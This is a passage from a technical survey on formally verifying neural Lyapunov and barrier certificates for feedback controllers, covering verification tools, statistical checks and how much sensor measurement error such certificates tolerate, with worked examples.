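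A separate argument can sometimes close the gap. Liu and colleagues start with a quadratic V from a linear approximation of the plant. Near the target, the derivative of V is a negative quadratic term plus terms that vanish faster, so V must decrease in some neighbourhood. They first certify a small sublevel set V ≤ c₁ under the linear controller, then use dReal to check only the shell c₁ ≤ V ≤ c, where near misses no longer prevent a proof.

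Barrier conditions do not have this problem if the target lies strictly inside the safe set. At the target, dh/dt is zero and −γh is negative, so the inequality dh/dt ≥ −γh holds with a margin.

### Whole-number variables for ReLU networks

Many networks use the ReLU function, max(z, 0), in each neuron. A neuron of this kind is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z. Mixed-integer programming represents the two cases by a variable a that must equal 0 or 1. If z is known to lie between L < 0 and U > 0, the constraints

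y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ Ua, y ≤ z − L(1 − a)

force y to equal max(z, 0). When a = 1 the second and fourth constraints give y = z, and when a = 0 the first and third give y = 0. All four are linear, so a standard optimiser can search for a state where V fails to decrease by the required amount. If the constraints have no solution, the condition holds.

If the limits L and U are too narrow, the program leaves out genuine states and its answer proves nothing, so Wu and colleagues compute them by passing intervals through the network layer by layer.

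The encoding is exact for the networks but not for the plant, whose equations usually contain curved functions. Wu and colleagues divide the region into cells and replace the plant's equations in each cell by linear upper and lower bounds. If p is the lowest corner of a cell and λ is the plant's Lipschitz constant, each component of the next state satisfies

fⱼ(p) − λΣ(xᵢ − pᵢ) ≤ fⱼ(x) ≤ fⱼ(p) + λΣ(xᵢ − pᵢ).

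They use tighter bounds where the equations are convex or monotone. The bounds allow more motions than the real plant, so the optimiser can return a counterexample that the plant would not produce. The verifier tests each one against the true equations and splits the cell if the counterexample is false.

The neurons account for most of the computation, because each additional ReLU doubles the number of on–off patterns, and in the worst case the optimiser has to check all of them.

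### Bounding a network over a box

Branch and bound computes a guaranteed lower bound on the margin by which a condition holds over a box of states, instead of solving for the exact worst state. If the bound is negative, it splits the box in two. Yang et al. and Shi et al. both do this with α,β-CROWN, a neural network verifier that runs on GPUs.

A network with two neurons is enough to show the calculation. For the running example, take V(x) = |x|, which is the ReLU network max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). The discrete-time closed loop is x⁺ = 0.9x. To prove that each step removes at least a twentieth of V wherever |x| ≤ 1, the verifier must show that the margin

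s(x) = 0.95V(x) − V(0.9x)

is never negative. The true margin is 0.05|x|.

If the input z of a neuron ranges from L < 0 to U > 0, two straight lines enclose its output:

αz ≤ max(z, 0) ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. In V(0.9x), the neurons' inputs are 0.9x and −0.9x, which both range from −0.9 to 0.9. The upper lines are 0.45x + 0.45 and −0.45x + 0.45. Their sum is 0.9, so V(0.9x) ≤ 0.9. For V(x), the lower lines with α = 0 give V(x) ≥ 0. Together these show only that s(x) ≥ −0.9, which doesn't settle the question. Plain interval arithmetic does worse and gives −1.8, because it treats the two neurons as unrelated and lets both reach their maximum at once.

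Splitting the box in two at x = 0 completes the proof. On the half from 0 to 1, the first neuron in each copy of V is always on and the second is always off, so no approximation is needed. The margin is 0.95x − 0.9x = 0.05x, which is never negative. The other half works the same way.

Splitting only at points other than zero would not have worked, because one box would still have zero strictly inside it. In any such box, the upper linear bound on V(0.9x) is positive at x = 0 and the lower linear bound on V is zero there, so the bound on s is negative however small the box is. Yang and colleagues changed the verifier's splitting rule to favour cuts through the target, where the margin of any Lyapunov condition is zero.

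For larger networks, α,β-CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each nonlinear operation with its enclosing lines until it has a single linear bound in terms of the state. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the verifier, compares the amount of computation in this pass to that in a gradient calculation. The verifier can process tens of thousands of boxes in parallel. A common rule is to split a box along the dimension where its width times the slope of the linear bound is largest.

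The certified region is a sublevel set, but the verifier accepts only boxes. Yang and colleagues solve this problem with the same condition they use in training, which covers the whole box but exempts states with V(x) ≥ ρ. A small box passes once the bounds prove that all its states are exempt or that all of them meet the full requirement. Yang and colleagues find the largest ρ that passes by bisection, repeating the whole verification for each candidate value.

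A verifier run can end in three ways. If the verifier finds a violation, either in its initial gradient search or later, the condition is disproved. If every box passes, the condition is proved. If time runs out first, the result is "unknown", which may mean that the verifier missed a violation or that its bounds were too loose to prove the condition.

### What verifiers can handle now

The tutorial by Li and colleagues covers continuous-time as well as discrete-time Lyapunov functions. For continuous time, the verifier adds the calculation of ∇V to the network's operations and bounds both together. It then checks that V decreases wherever c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂, and that the motion points inward wherever the sublevel set V ≤ c₂ meets the edge of the box. This proves that every trajectory starting in that set enters the smaller set V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. Excluding a sublevel set from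 the decrease check therefore gives a neater result than excluding a ball, which the state may leave and re-enter.

In discrete time, the tutorial's introductory example instead allows a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ in the decrease condition. The condition requires V to fall by a tenth per step, so with the tolerance, a successful check proves V(x⁺) < 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶. Applying this inequality repeatedly shows that V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁵, but not that it reaches zero.

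The same tool verifies barrier functions, including control barrier functions for which no controller has been chosen. If the control enters the plant's equations linearly and its limits form a polytope (a box, for example), the best control for raising h is at a corner, so the verifier only has to compare the corners at each state. In the earlier example with |u| ≤ ½, comparing −½ and ½ at x = 1 is enough to reject h = 1 − x².

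Yang and colleagues compared bound propagation with mixed-integer programming on identical networks, all trained with the code of Wu and colleagues:

| System | State variables | Mixed-integer method | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 7.8 s | 11.3 s |
| Path tracking | 2 | 13.3 s | 11.7 s |
| Cart with a balanced pole | 4 | 448 s | 129 s |
| PVTOL aircraft model | 6 | 1,935 s | 217 s |

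Most of the 11.3 seconds for the pendulum is α,β-CROWN's startup time. The advantage grows with problem size, reaching a factor of about nine for PVTOL, a planar model of a drone that takes off and lands vertically.

The PVTOL times are comparable with each other, but neither measures a complete proof. Yang and colleagues found that the earlier verification had skipped states it was meant to check, and they timed their own verifier on the same reduced region to compare speeds fairly. The intended check covered every state in the box −1 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 except a small cube around the target, where all six variables are below 0.1 in absolute value. The optimiser made no mistake, but it proved a different statement from the one the paper reported, because the code tested the smallest absolute value instead of the largest. It therefore skipped every state in which any one of the variables was below 0.1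 in absolute value. These states make up 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, of the box, whereas the cube is only a millionth of it, and they include every state in which the drone is nearly level.

The number of state variables remains the main limit on verification. For networks trained by their own method, Yang and colleagues needed 33 seconds to verify the pendulum, 1.1 hours for the planar quadrotor, and 8.9 hours for a quadrotor with a distance sensor, where the state and the estimation error together have eight dimensions. Shi and colleagues, who train on boxes, later cut the two quadrotor times to 49 seconds and 0.8 hours, while certifying larger regions, by starting the verifier from the boxes left over from training. Without these boxes, the eight-dimensional check had not finished after 12 hours.

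Even so, the number of boxes the verifier visited rose steeply, from 12 for the pendulum with the larger torque limit to about 18,000 for the cart and pole, 154 million for the planar quadrotor and 2.7 billion for the eight-dimensional system. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they, like earlier researchers, treat only low-dimensional systems, and that verification may become impossible when the dimension is too large.

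### Covering the region with samples

Samples can also give a proof if we know how fast the condition can change between them. Let s(x) again be the margin by which a condition holds, and let L be a Lipschitz constant for s. Suppose that every state in the region is within a distance r of some sample, so that r is the covering radius. For any state x and its nearest sample xᵢ,

s(x) ≥ s(xᵢ) − L|x − xᵢ| ≥ s(xᵢ) − Lr.

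If the margin at every sample is greater than Lr, then s is positive everywhere, including at states that nobody sampled.

The difficulty is the number of samples. With L = 10 and a margin of 0.01 at the samples, the covering radius must be below 0.001. If we measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, each sample covers a cube of side about 0.002. A box of side 2 then needs about 1,000 samples along each axis, or 10⁶ in two dimensions and 10¹⁸ in six. At a billion evaluations per second, the six-dimensional check would take about 32 years. With Euclidean distance, the same kind of grid needs twice as many samples in two dimensions and 216 times as many in six.

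Branch and bound also takes exponentially longer as the dimension grows, but it can use large boxes where the margin is large and small ones only where necessary. Its linear bounds follow the slope of the function, while the covering argument assumes the steepest possible descent in every direction around each sample.

Near the target, a Lyapunov condition causes the same trouble for grids as it does for dReal. In the running example, the margin −dV/dt is 2x², which is below 0.01 for |x| < 0.07. No fixed grid can prove the condition right up to the target.

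L must also be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole expression, which combines the plant, the controller and V. Multiplying bounds for the separate parts gives a valid L, but often one far larger than necessary, and the number of samples required grows as L to the power of the dimension. Estimating L from the samples gives a smaller value but no proof. Shi and colleagues note that a 2020 method for neural certificates assumed a Lipschitz constant that its developers did not compute in practice. A grid check without a valid L, such as Pauli and Barreau's, shows only whether the condition holds at the grid points.

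### Statistical guarantees

Random sampling can support a weaker claim that doesn't depend on the dimension or on a Lipschitz constant. If a fraction p of the region violates a condition, then N independent, uniformly random samples all miss the violation with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−pN). If p were above 0.000014, a million samples would all miss it with probability less than one in a million. So if a million samples include no violation, we can conclude with very high confidence that at least 99.9986% of the region satisfies the condition.

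The samples must be new, because if training has already used them to adjust the certificate, the absence of violations is partly a result of that adjustment. Scenario bounds account for this in certain optimisation problems, mainly convex ones, by requiring more samples as the number of adjustable parameters increases. Neural networks have many parameters and non-convex losses, so it's usually simpler to test the finished certificate on new samples.

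Even a small violating fraction may matter. In six dimensions, a cube one tenth as wide as the region occupies a millionth of its volume, and a million random samples would all miss it 37% of the time. Trajectories also concentrate, because a controller steers many of them through the same places. Lyapunov and barrier proofs require their inequality to hold at every state a trajectory passes through, so an inequality that holds on 99.9986% of a region does not prove that any set is invariant.

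Simulating whole trajectories, as in the test of the twelve-variable quadrotor, gives a more direct result. If the starting states are drawn independently at random from the region and every trajectory converges, the same calculation gives an upper bound on the fraction of starting states that fail, but it cannot show that this fraction is zero.

Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, try to estimate the worst case itself. Their method looks for the maximum of dV/dt over the region outside a small inner set, which a separate local analysis must certify. If the maximum is negative, V decreases everywhere. The procedure has four steps:

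- Many search paths climb towards high values of dV/dt, with random noise added at each step so that they don't all stop at the nearest peak.
- The method divides the final values into blocks and keeps only the largest value in each block.
- It fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima, of a type that has a finite upper end. This end is the estimate of the true maximum.
- It repeats the fit on resampled data to obtain an upper confidence limit, and accepts the certificate if this limit is below zero and the distribution fits the data adequately.

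The third step relies on how rarely random samples come close to a peak. If dV/dt drops below its maximum in proportion to the distance from the peak raised to the power p, then in n dimensions the probability that a sampled value lies within z of the maximum is proportional to z^(n/p). The largest values in large blocks of samples then follow a distribution with shape parameter ξ = −p/n and upper endpoint μ − σ/ξ, where μ and σ are the fitted location and scale.

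These formulas also suggest that in high dimensions, a small error in the fitted ξ moves the estimate a long way. For an ordinary rounded peak (p = 2), the upper end is μ + σ in two dimensions, only a little beyond the data, but μ + 250σ in 500 dimensions.

The method also assumes that the search paths have run long enough to reach their theoretical long-run distribution, and that the maximum is an isolated peak rather than a plateau. A finite run cannot in general confirm the first assumption. If every path misses a narrow peak, the data may still fit the distribution perfectly and give the wrong maximum. Zanotta and colleagues therefore describe the result as a conditional statistical certificate.

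They tested SCORE on a two-dimensional Van der Pol oscillator, whose exact region of attraction is known. Sum-of-squares programming, which proves that a polynomial is non-negative by writing it as a sum of squares, certified 95% of the region. SCORE certified 83% with the same Lyapunov function, at a confidence level of 99%, and 37% with a simpler function of their own.

In a scaling test with a ten-minute limit, SMT solvers handled neural Lyapunov functions in at most 10 dimensions and sum-of-squares programming reached 20, while SCORE accepted a certificate in 500. However, the test system was linear, and standard matrix calculations can directly determine whether a linear system of that size is stable. SCORE also used its simpler function instead of a neural network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the verification method. The result shows that SCORE runs quickly in 500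 dimensions, but not yet that it is reliable for a nonlinear system of that size.

### The state that the controller receives

Like the training losses, all these checks for state feedback evaluate V, the plant and the controller at the same x. In the running example, the SMT query contains 2x(x − 2x), so the solver would return the same result whether the real sensor was perfect or wrong by half a metre. The output-feedback checks include the observer's initial error but still treat every sensor output as exact.

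The tutorial by Li and colleagues shows how to give the verifier an unknown bounded disturbance w as a further input, so that the next state is f(x, π(x), w). The controller in this formula still receives the true state x, so adding w does not by itself cover measurement error. To cover it, the user must replace π(x) with π(x + e) and have the verifier check every state and every error e up to the bound ε.

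## How much measurement error does an ordinary certificate tolerate?

A nominal certificate does not account for measurement error, but it usually tolerates some. If V falls by at least a fraction κ at each step, a small enough measurement error shrinks the decrease without making V rise. Sontag notes that with a continuous controller, a Lyapunov proof gives some robustness to small measurement errors, because f(x, π(x + e)) changes continuously with e. A discontinuous controller may have no such margin. Lipschitz constants can be used to calculate an error size that the certificate tolerates.

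### From a sensor error to a rise in V

Suppose a certificate satisfies V(f(x, π(x))) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) wherever V(x) ≤ ρ. The controller now receives x + e instead of x, with |e| ≤ ε. Let L_π be the Lipschitz constant of the controller, L_u that of f with respect to u, and L_V that of V. Then:

- the control changes by at most L_π ε,
- the next state therefore moves by at most L_u L_π ε,
- the next value of V therefore rises by at most L_V L_u L_π ε.

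Writing c for this last product, we get

V(f(x, π(x + e))) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + c.

*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses the middle step for a different purpose. Its neural network imitates a slower controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. The imitation makes the control slightly wrong, and the paper treats the effect as a bounded disturbance to the state.

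If V(x) ≤ ρ, the next value is at most (1 − κ)ρ + c. This is no greater than ρ if c ≤ κρ, so the sublevel set V ≤ ρ stays invariant whenever

ε ≤ κρ / (L_V L_u L_π).

We can call the largest ε for which the set really is invariant its tolerance. The formula gives a lower bound on the tolerance.

The constants must hold wherever the argument uses them, including just outside the certified region, because the measurement x + e may lie there and so may the next state, until we have shown that it doesn't. If the region ends at a side of the training box, the next state must also land inside the box. Ledesma Martin and Pauli, for example, choose an outer region that contains every state the system can reach in one step from the verified region. They calculate those steps from the exact state, so the outer region would have to be larger with measurement error.

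The value of ρ depends on how V is scaled. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) point out in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* that a Lyapunov function remains valid when multiplied by any positive constant. Doubling V doubles both ρ and L_V, which leaves the formula unchanged. Since V(x) ≤ L_V|x|, every state on the edge of the set is at least ρ/L_V from the target. The formula therefore gives at most κr/(L_u L_π), where r is the distance from the target to the nearest point on the edge.

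### Convergence to a neighbourhood

Applying the inequality for V step after step gives

V(x_k) ≤ (1 − κ)ᵏ V(x₀) + c/κ.

The first term vanishes as k grows, but the second remains. The state therefore converges to the set V ≤ c/κ, but not necessarily to the target. Control theorists call a system ultimately bounded if every trajectory from some region enters a fixed ball around the target within a time that depends only on how far away it starts, and then stays there.

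The radius of that ball can be much larger than the distance at which V stops decreasing. Suppose V lies between a₁|x|² and a₂|x|² and decreases everywhere outside a ball of radius μ. The formula that Wei and colleagues prove then gives a final radius of μ√(a₂/a₁), which is 10μ if a₂ is 100 times a₁. The sublevel sets of such a V are long and thin, so a state can leave the small ball in a direction in which V is steep, then drift far along a direction in which V is shallow, without V increasing.

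Under this bound, the final set shrinks to the target as ε goes to zero. The survey by Dawson and colleagues reports a similar property for contraction metrics, which certify that neighbouring trajectories approach each other. A controller with such a certificate tracks its reference trajectory with an error proportional to the size of the disturbance.

None of this applies once ε exceeds the tolerance. *State measurement error-to-state stability results based on approximate discrete-time models* (Vallarella and Haimovich, 2018) gives a numerical example in which a bounded measurement error makes a digitally controlled system diverge. Without the error, the system is semiglobally practically stable, meaning roughly that fast enough sampling brings it close to the target from any bounded set of starting states.

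### Continuous time and barrier functions

In continuous time, the same argument turns dV/dt ≤ −λV into

dV/dt ≤ −λV + c,

where L_u now measures how much the velocity dx/dt changes with u. The set V ≤ ρ is invariant if c ≤ λρ, and V eventually settles at or below c/λ.

*Lyapunov Neural ODE State-Feedback Control Policies* (2024) derives a similar bound, in which a perturbation of size ε̄ raises dV/dt by at most L_V L_f ε̄, where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop. The paper concludes that an exponentially stable system remains exponentially stable when its initial state is perturbed. The effect of an initial perturbation dies out, but sensor error is present at every moment and can keep the state away from the target indefinitely.

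For a barrier function with dh/dt ≥ −γh, the corresponding inequality is

dh/dt ≥ −γh − c_h, where c_h = L_h L_u L_π ε.

At the edge of the safe set, h = 0 and the inequality allows h to fall at a rate of up to c_h. An ordinary barrier certificate therefore doesn't guarantee that the original safe set tolerates any measurement error. In the running example, the controller u = −x gives dx/dt = 0, so every state stays where it is and h = 1 − x² satisfies the barrier condition throughout the safe set |x| ≤ 1. With a constant measurement error e, the motion becomes dx/dt = −e. Any nonzero e, however small, eventually pushes the state out of the safe set, and |x| then grows without bound.

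Something survives if the nominal barrier condition also holds outside the safe set, where h is negative and the condition forces the state back. The inequality can then be written as

d(h + c_h/γ)/dt ≥ −γ(h + c_h/γ),

which is the barrier condition for the larger set h ≥ −c_h/γ. The system may leave the original safe set but not this inflated one. The controller u = −x fails this requirement because it never moves the state back.

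The original safe set stays invariant for every ε < m/(L_h L_u L_π) if the closed loop has a margin m > 0 at the set's edge, meaning that dh/dt ≥ m at every state with h = 0. A barrier function made from a Lyapunov function, h = ρ − V, always has such a margin, with m = λρ. For other barrier functions, designers have to build it in. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) treats an error in the estimated state as an error in the control and adds a term to the barrier condition to compensate.

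### The running example

With u = −2(x + e), the 0.1-second model becomes

x⁺ = x + 0.1(x − 2x − 2e) = 0.9x − 0.2e.

Therefore |x⁺| ≤ 0.9|x| + 0.2ε. The right-hand side is smaller than |x| whenever |x| > 2ε, so the state settles within 2ε of the target. The safe set |x| ≤ 1 is invariant if 0.9 + 0.2ε ≤ 1, which means ε ≤ 0.5.

A constant bias attains the bound. If e = ε at every step, the state converges to x = −2ε, the solution of x = 0.9x − 0.2ε. With ε = 0.1, for example, the state settles at x = −0.2. The sensor there reads −0.1, so the controller applies u = 0.2, which cancels the plant's outward motion of −0.2. At ε = 0.5 the bias holds the state at the edge of the safe set, and any larger bias takes it outside, so no proof could raise the tolerance above 0.5.

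The choice of V affects how closely the general formula matches these values. With V = |x|, the constants are κ = 0.1, L_V = 1, L_u = 0.1 and L_π = 2, and the formula gives exactly ε ≤ 0.5. With V = x², κ is 0.19 and L_V is 2 on the safe set, which gives ε ≤ 0.475.

The estimate of the final neighbourhood is even less accurate. For ε = 0.01, V = x² gives c/κ = 0.021, so |x| ≤ 0.145, although the state settles within 0.02. The estimate is loose because it uses the slope of V at the edge of the safe set, and V is much flatter near the target. Recalculating L_V on the smaller set just found, and repeating, shrinks the estimate towards 2.1ε.

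In continuous time, the closed loop is dx/dt = −x − 2e, and the limits are again 2ε and 0.5. The barrier calculation also gives 0.5. The margin at the edge is m = 2 and L_h L_u L_π = 2 × 1 × 2 = 4, so the largest tolerated error is 2/4 = 0.5.

### Multiplying Lipschitz constants

The quickest way to estimate a trained network's tolerance is to use the formula. Multiplying together the largest stretching factor of each weight matrix gives an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant if the activation functions have slopes of at most 1. Wei and colleagues avoid this calculation by building networks whose layers cannot stretch distances and then scaling the networks by a chosen constant. Clipping the control to the actuator's limits does not increase the Lipschitz constant.

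This estimate is sound, but it can be far too low. One reason is that it assumes that the worst directions of V, the plant and the controller all line up. Consider the cart from before, with position p, speed v, V = p² + pv + v² and u = −p − v. Errors e_p and e_v in the two measurements give

dV/dt = −V − (p + 2v)(e_p + e_v).

On the edge of the set V ≤ 1, |p + 2v| is at most 2, and |e_p + e_v| is at most √2 ε. The set therefore stays invariant up to ε = 1/(2√2), or about 0.354. The product formula gives only 0.289, with √6 as the steepest slope of V on the set, L_u = 1 and L_π = √2. Its value is lower because it uses the steepest slope of V, which is in a direction that combines position and speed, whereas an error in the control can change only the acceleration.

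The formula underestimates the tolerance far more when one part of the loop is steep and another part compensates. In Sontag's plant dx/dt = x + u³ with u = −∛(2x), the controller is infinitely steep at zero, so the formula gives a tolerance of zero. But the plant cubes u, so with a measurement error e the closed loop is dx/dt = x − 2(x + e) = −x − 2e. This is the same as in the running example, and the true tolerance is again 0.5.

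Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, argue that a Lipschitz bound is usually loose even when the constant is exact. For example, let x⁺ = 0.5x + u, with x starting at zero and the controller u = −(x + e) clipped to ±0.3. The controller's exact Lipschitz constant is 1. A control of size 1 at every step could move the state by up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, so the gain from control to state is 2. The standard argument fails because it requires the product of these two gains to be below 1, and here the product is 2. But the control never exceeds 0.3 in size, so |x| never exceeds 0.6, whatever the measurement error. Wang and colleagues replace the Lipschitz constant with this kind of bound on the network's output, which they compute with a neural network verifier. On a cart-and-pole task, their certified result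 was five times better than the Lipschitz method's.

### Verifying the state and the error together

A verifier can also check the invariance condition directly. For a fixed ε, it must prove that

V(f(x, π(x + e))) ≤ ρ for every x with V(x) ≤ ρ and every e with |e| ≤ ε.

The verifier bounds the whole expression at once, so it can take account of the directions and cancellations that a product of constants ignores.

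*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) uses α,β-CROWN to verify a condition of this form for disturbances and model uncertainty. It fixes the size of the disturbance and bisects to find the largest ρ that passes. To measure the tolerance of an existing certificate, we can instead fix ρ and bisect on ε. This works because a larger ε permits every error that a smaller one does, so if the condition holds for some ε, it holds for all smaller values.

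In the running example, the condition passes at ε = 0.4, where the next state x⁺ never exceeds 0.98 in magnitude. It fails at ε = 0.6, because x = 1 and e = −0.6 give x⁺ = 1.02. Further tests narrow the interval around 0.5. With a real network, some tests may be inconclusive. Bisection must count these as failures, so the result can be below the true tolerance.

The tutorial by Li and colleagues gives a related condition that also covers convergence. In its notation, an outside input w may raise V by at most ψ(w) at each step:

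V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w).

If ψ(w) never exceeds ν, and ν/κ ≤ ρ, the sublevel set is invariant. Replacing w with e and choosing ψ(e) = σ|e| gives the earlier result with σ in place of L_V L_u L_π. The verifier can test values of σ directly, and one successful check also bounds the final neighbourhood for every smaller ε.

Treating measurement errors as extra inputs enlarges the space the verifier must search. If every state variable has its own error, the number of inputs doubles, from two to four for the pendulum and from six to twelve for the planar quadrotor. Twelve inputs would exceed the eight of the largest system that Yang and colleagues verified. The computation needed may grow less than one would expect from these counts, because an exact sensor adds no inputs and the verifier may seldom need to split the range of the errors when ε is small.

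### Searching for a harmful error

Projected gradient ascent can search for a state x in the set and an error e within the limit ε that together make the next value of V exceed ρ. If it finds such a pair, the tolerance is below ε, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the certificate tolerates ε. The search can therefore give only an upper limit on the tolerance, while verifying the same certificate gives a lower one.

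Random simulation is even weaker evidence of robustness. Wang and colleagues designed an attack that chooses a harmful error at every time step, and it found failures that exhaustive random simulation did not.

A violation shows that the state can leave one sublevel set, but leaving it may not be dangerous. At ε = 0.36, the cart can leave the set V ≤ 1, but its closed loop is linear and stable, so its state stays bounded under any bounded error. To show that a real failure is possible, the search must follow the whole trajectory.

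The designer must then compare the tolerance with the error in the state the controller receives. When an observer supplies the state, this error can be much larger than the sensor noise. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers* (2026) certifies a neural observer for the Van der Pol oscillator. With sensor noise of at most 0.033, or about 1% of the peak output, the certified bound on the long-run error in the state estimate is 0.685. Without a tighter bound, a certificate for a controller using this observer would need a tolerance of at least 0.685, about 20 times the maximum noise.

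### Region size and tolerance

Research on neural certificates often compares methods by the size of the certified region of attraction. This size does not indicate how much measurement error the controller can tolerate. In the running example with u = −kx, the closed loop is

x⁺ = (1.1 − 0.1k)x − 0.1ke.

Without errors, every k between 1 and 21 brings every starting state to the target, so the region of attraction is the whole line.

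| Gain k | Next state without error | State settles within | Tolerance of the set \|x\| ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.999x | 101ε | 0.01 |
| 1.51 | 0.949x | 3.0ε | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.9x | 2ε | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1.1ε | 0.91 |
| 20 | −0.9x | 20ε | 0.05 |

Gains of k = 2 and k = 20 both shrink |x| by a tenth per step, but the controller with k = 20 reacts ten times as strongly to an error and tolerates only a tenth as much error. At k = 20, the worst error changes sign at every step, so it always adds to the overshoot. The controller with k = 1.01 has the lowest gain in the table but also the smallest tolerance, because it corrects the state so slowly that errors accumulate.

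Tolerance depends on the decrease relative to the steepness, which is κ/L_π in this example. A penalty on large network weights lowers L_π but may lower κ proportionally more, so it does not by itself make a controller more tolerant. The training loss in the earlier example also reached zero at the gain of 1.51, well below the gain with the greatest tolerance.

For fixed κ and fixed Lipschitz constants, a larger ρ raises the tolerance of the sublevel set, but methods that enlarge the region need not keep these quantities fixed. For example, Ledesma Martin and Pauli's ring-by-ring expansion requires only that V strictly decrease, however slightly. The edge of the resulting region may therefore lie close to states where V barely decreases, and even a small measurement error there could make V rise. A larger region also does not improve the final accuracy, because the bound c/κ does not contain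 ρ.

### Published measurements

Few published studies quantify how much measurement error a neural controller and its Lyapunov or barrier function tolerate. The closest results apply reachability analysis to trained controllers without such a certificate. This analysis computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach within a given time.

*Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) includes measurement noise in this calculation and demonstrates it on a quadrotor model. Splitting the set of starting states into smaller pieces gave bounds ten times tighter than an earlier method's, in half the time.

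In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) vary the error bound, ε. At each training step, they pass the whole set of possible measurements through the controller and penalise a large spread in the resulting controls. They then use reachability analysis to calculate a guaranteed lower bound on performance as ε increases. Their controllers could be verified for errors up to nine times larger than was possible for controllers trained by other methods. On a quadrotor that moves only vertically, a controller trained with ε = 0.1 still passed verification at ε = 0.15.

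These tests also show why a gradient search cannot replace verification. Controllers trained against particular attacks performed better than ordinary ones under those attacks, but their guaranteed performance was no better. There was also a tradeoff between robustness and speed, since the most robust quadrotor controller flew more slowly and reached its goal later.

Wendl and colleagues prove their bounds only up to a fixed time. A sublevel set that passes the joint check over x and e stays invariant indefinitely, but this guarantee does not cover starting states outside the set.

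## Can an arbitrarily small measurement error defeat a valid certificate?

An arbitrarily small measurement error can defeat a valid certificate if the controller switches abruptly between two ways around an obstacle, because the error can keep reversing the switch. Arbitrarily small errors can also defeat a certificate that covers an unbounded region, even if the controller is smooth. On a closed and bounded region, a continuous controller whose Lyapunov function strictly decreases always tolerates some error, though perhaps very little.

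### Steering around an obstacle

Suppose a robot drives forward at 1 m/s towards a flat obstacle 1 m wide. Let d be its distance from the obstacle and y its sideways offset from the obstacle's centre line. The controller uses only the sign of the measured offset ŷ = y + e, where e is the measurement error. It moves the robot right at speed v = 1 m/s if ŷ ≥ 0, and left at the same speed otherwise. The robot gets past if |y| ≥ 0.5 m when d reaches zero.

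With exact measurements, the barrier function h = |y| + d − 0.5 proves that the controller is safe. The offset |y| grows at 1 m/s while the remaining distance d shrinks at 1 m/s, so h stays constant. If h starts non-negative, |y| is at least 0.5 m on arrival, when d = 0. Every starting offset is safe from a metre away, because h is then at least 0.5.

If the controller updates every τ seconds, the robot moves sideways by vτ between updates. An error of size ε can change the sign of ŷ only while the robot is in the band |y| ≤ ε. If vτ is greater than 2ε, one step in either direction takes the robot out of the band, and every later measurement has the correct sign. If vτ is less than 2ε, the error can keep the robot in the band. From y = vτ/2, a wrong sign sends it to −vτ/2, another wrong sign sends it back, and it zigzags into the obstacle.

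The tolerance is therefore vτ/2, which is 5 mm at a speed of 1 m/s and an update interval of 0.01 s. Updating ten times as often reduces it to 0.5 mm. In continuous time the tolerance is zero, although h is still a valid certificate for exact measurements.

Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues prove in *Robust hybrid controllers for continuous-time systems with applications to obstacle avoidance* that in continuous time, no controller that uses only the current state, even a discontinuous one, can robustly reach a target from every starting point while avoiding an obstacle. Arbitrarily small, piecewise constant noise can keep the state away from the target.

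Even without noise, a continuous controller cannot jump from steering left to steering right around an obstacle. At some offset between the two, it commands no sideways motion, and a robot that starts there may drive straight into the obstacle or stop in front of it. *N-dimensional Convex Obstacle Avoidance using Hybrid Feedback Control (Extended version)* (2024) explains that such controllers can at best reach the target from almost every starting point.

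### Slower sampling and memory

The robot tolerates some measurement error when it samples slowly because it keeps each choice long enough to leave the region where the error could change that choice. *Clocks and Insensitivity to Small Measurement Errors* (Sontag, 1999) shows that a similar approach works for any plant that some controller can stabilise, even if that controller is discontinuous or changes with time.

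Sontag's survey gives a precise version. For any starting radius R and smaller final radius r, there is a controller that brings every state starting within R of the target to within r and keeps it there, provided that no sampling interval is too long and the error is at most a fixed multiple of the shortest interval. Malisoff and Sontag, in *Asymptotic Controllability and Input-to-State Stabilization*, describe this as sampling "quickly enough" but "not too quickly". They also extend the result to actuator errors for plants in which the control enters linearly.

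The proof compares two trajectories under the same control, one from the true state and one from the measured state. Suppose that V falls at a rate of at least m along the trajectory from the measured state. The two trajectories start at most ε apart, and after τ seconds they are at most e^(ℓτ)ε apart, where ℓ is the plant's Lipschitz constant with respect to the state. Along the true trajectory, V therefore changes by at most

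−mτ + L_V(1 + e^(ℓτ))ε,

which is negative whenever ε < mτ / (L_V(1 + e^(ℓτ))). For the robot, −|y| plays the part of V, with m = v, L_V = 1 and ℓ = 0, and the formula gives exactly vτ/2. Unlike the margin formula for continuous controllers, this one does not contain the controller's Lipschitz constant, so it also covers controllers that switch.

A controller with memory can commit to a direction in the same way without updating less often. One option in Sontag's survey is to keep the chosen direction for a minimum time. To tolerate errors of 5 cm, the robot must keep its direction for more than 0.1 s, but it can still update its other controls every 0.01 s.

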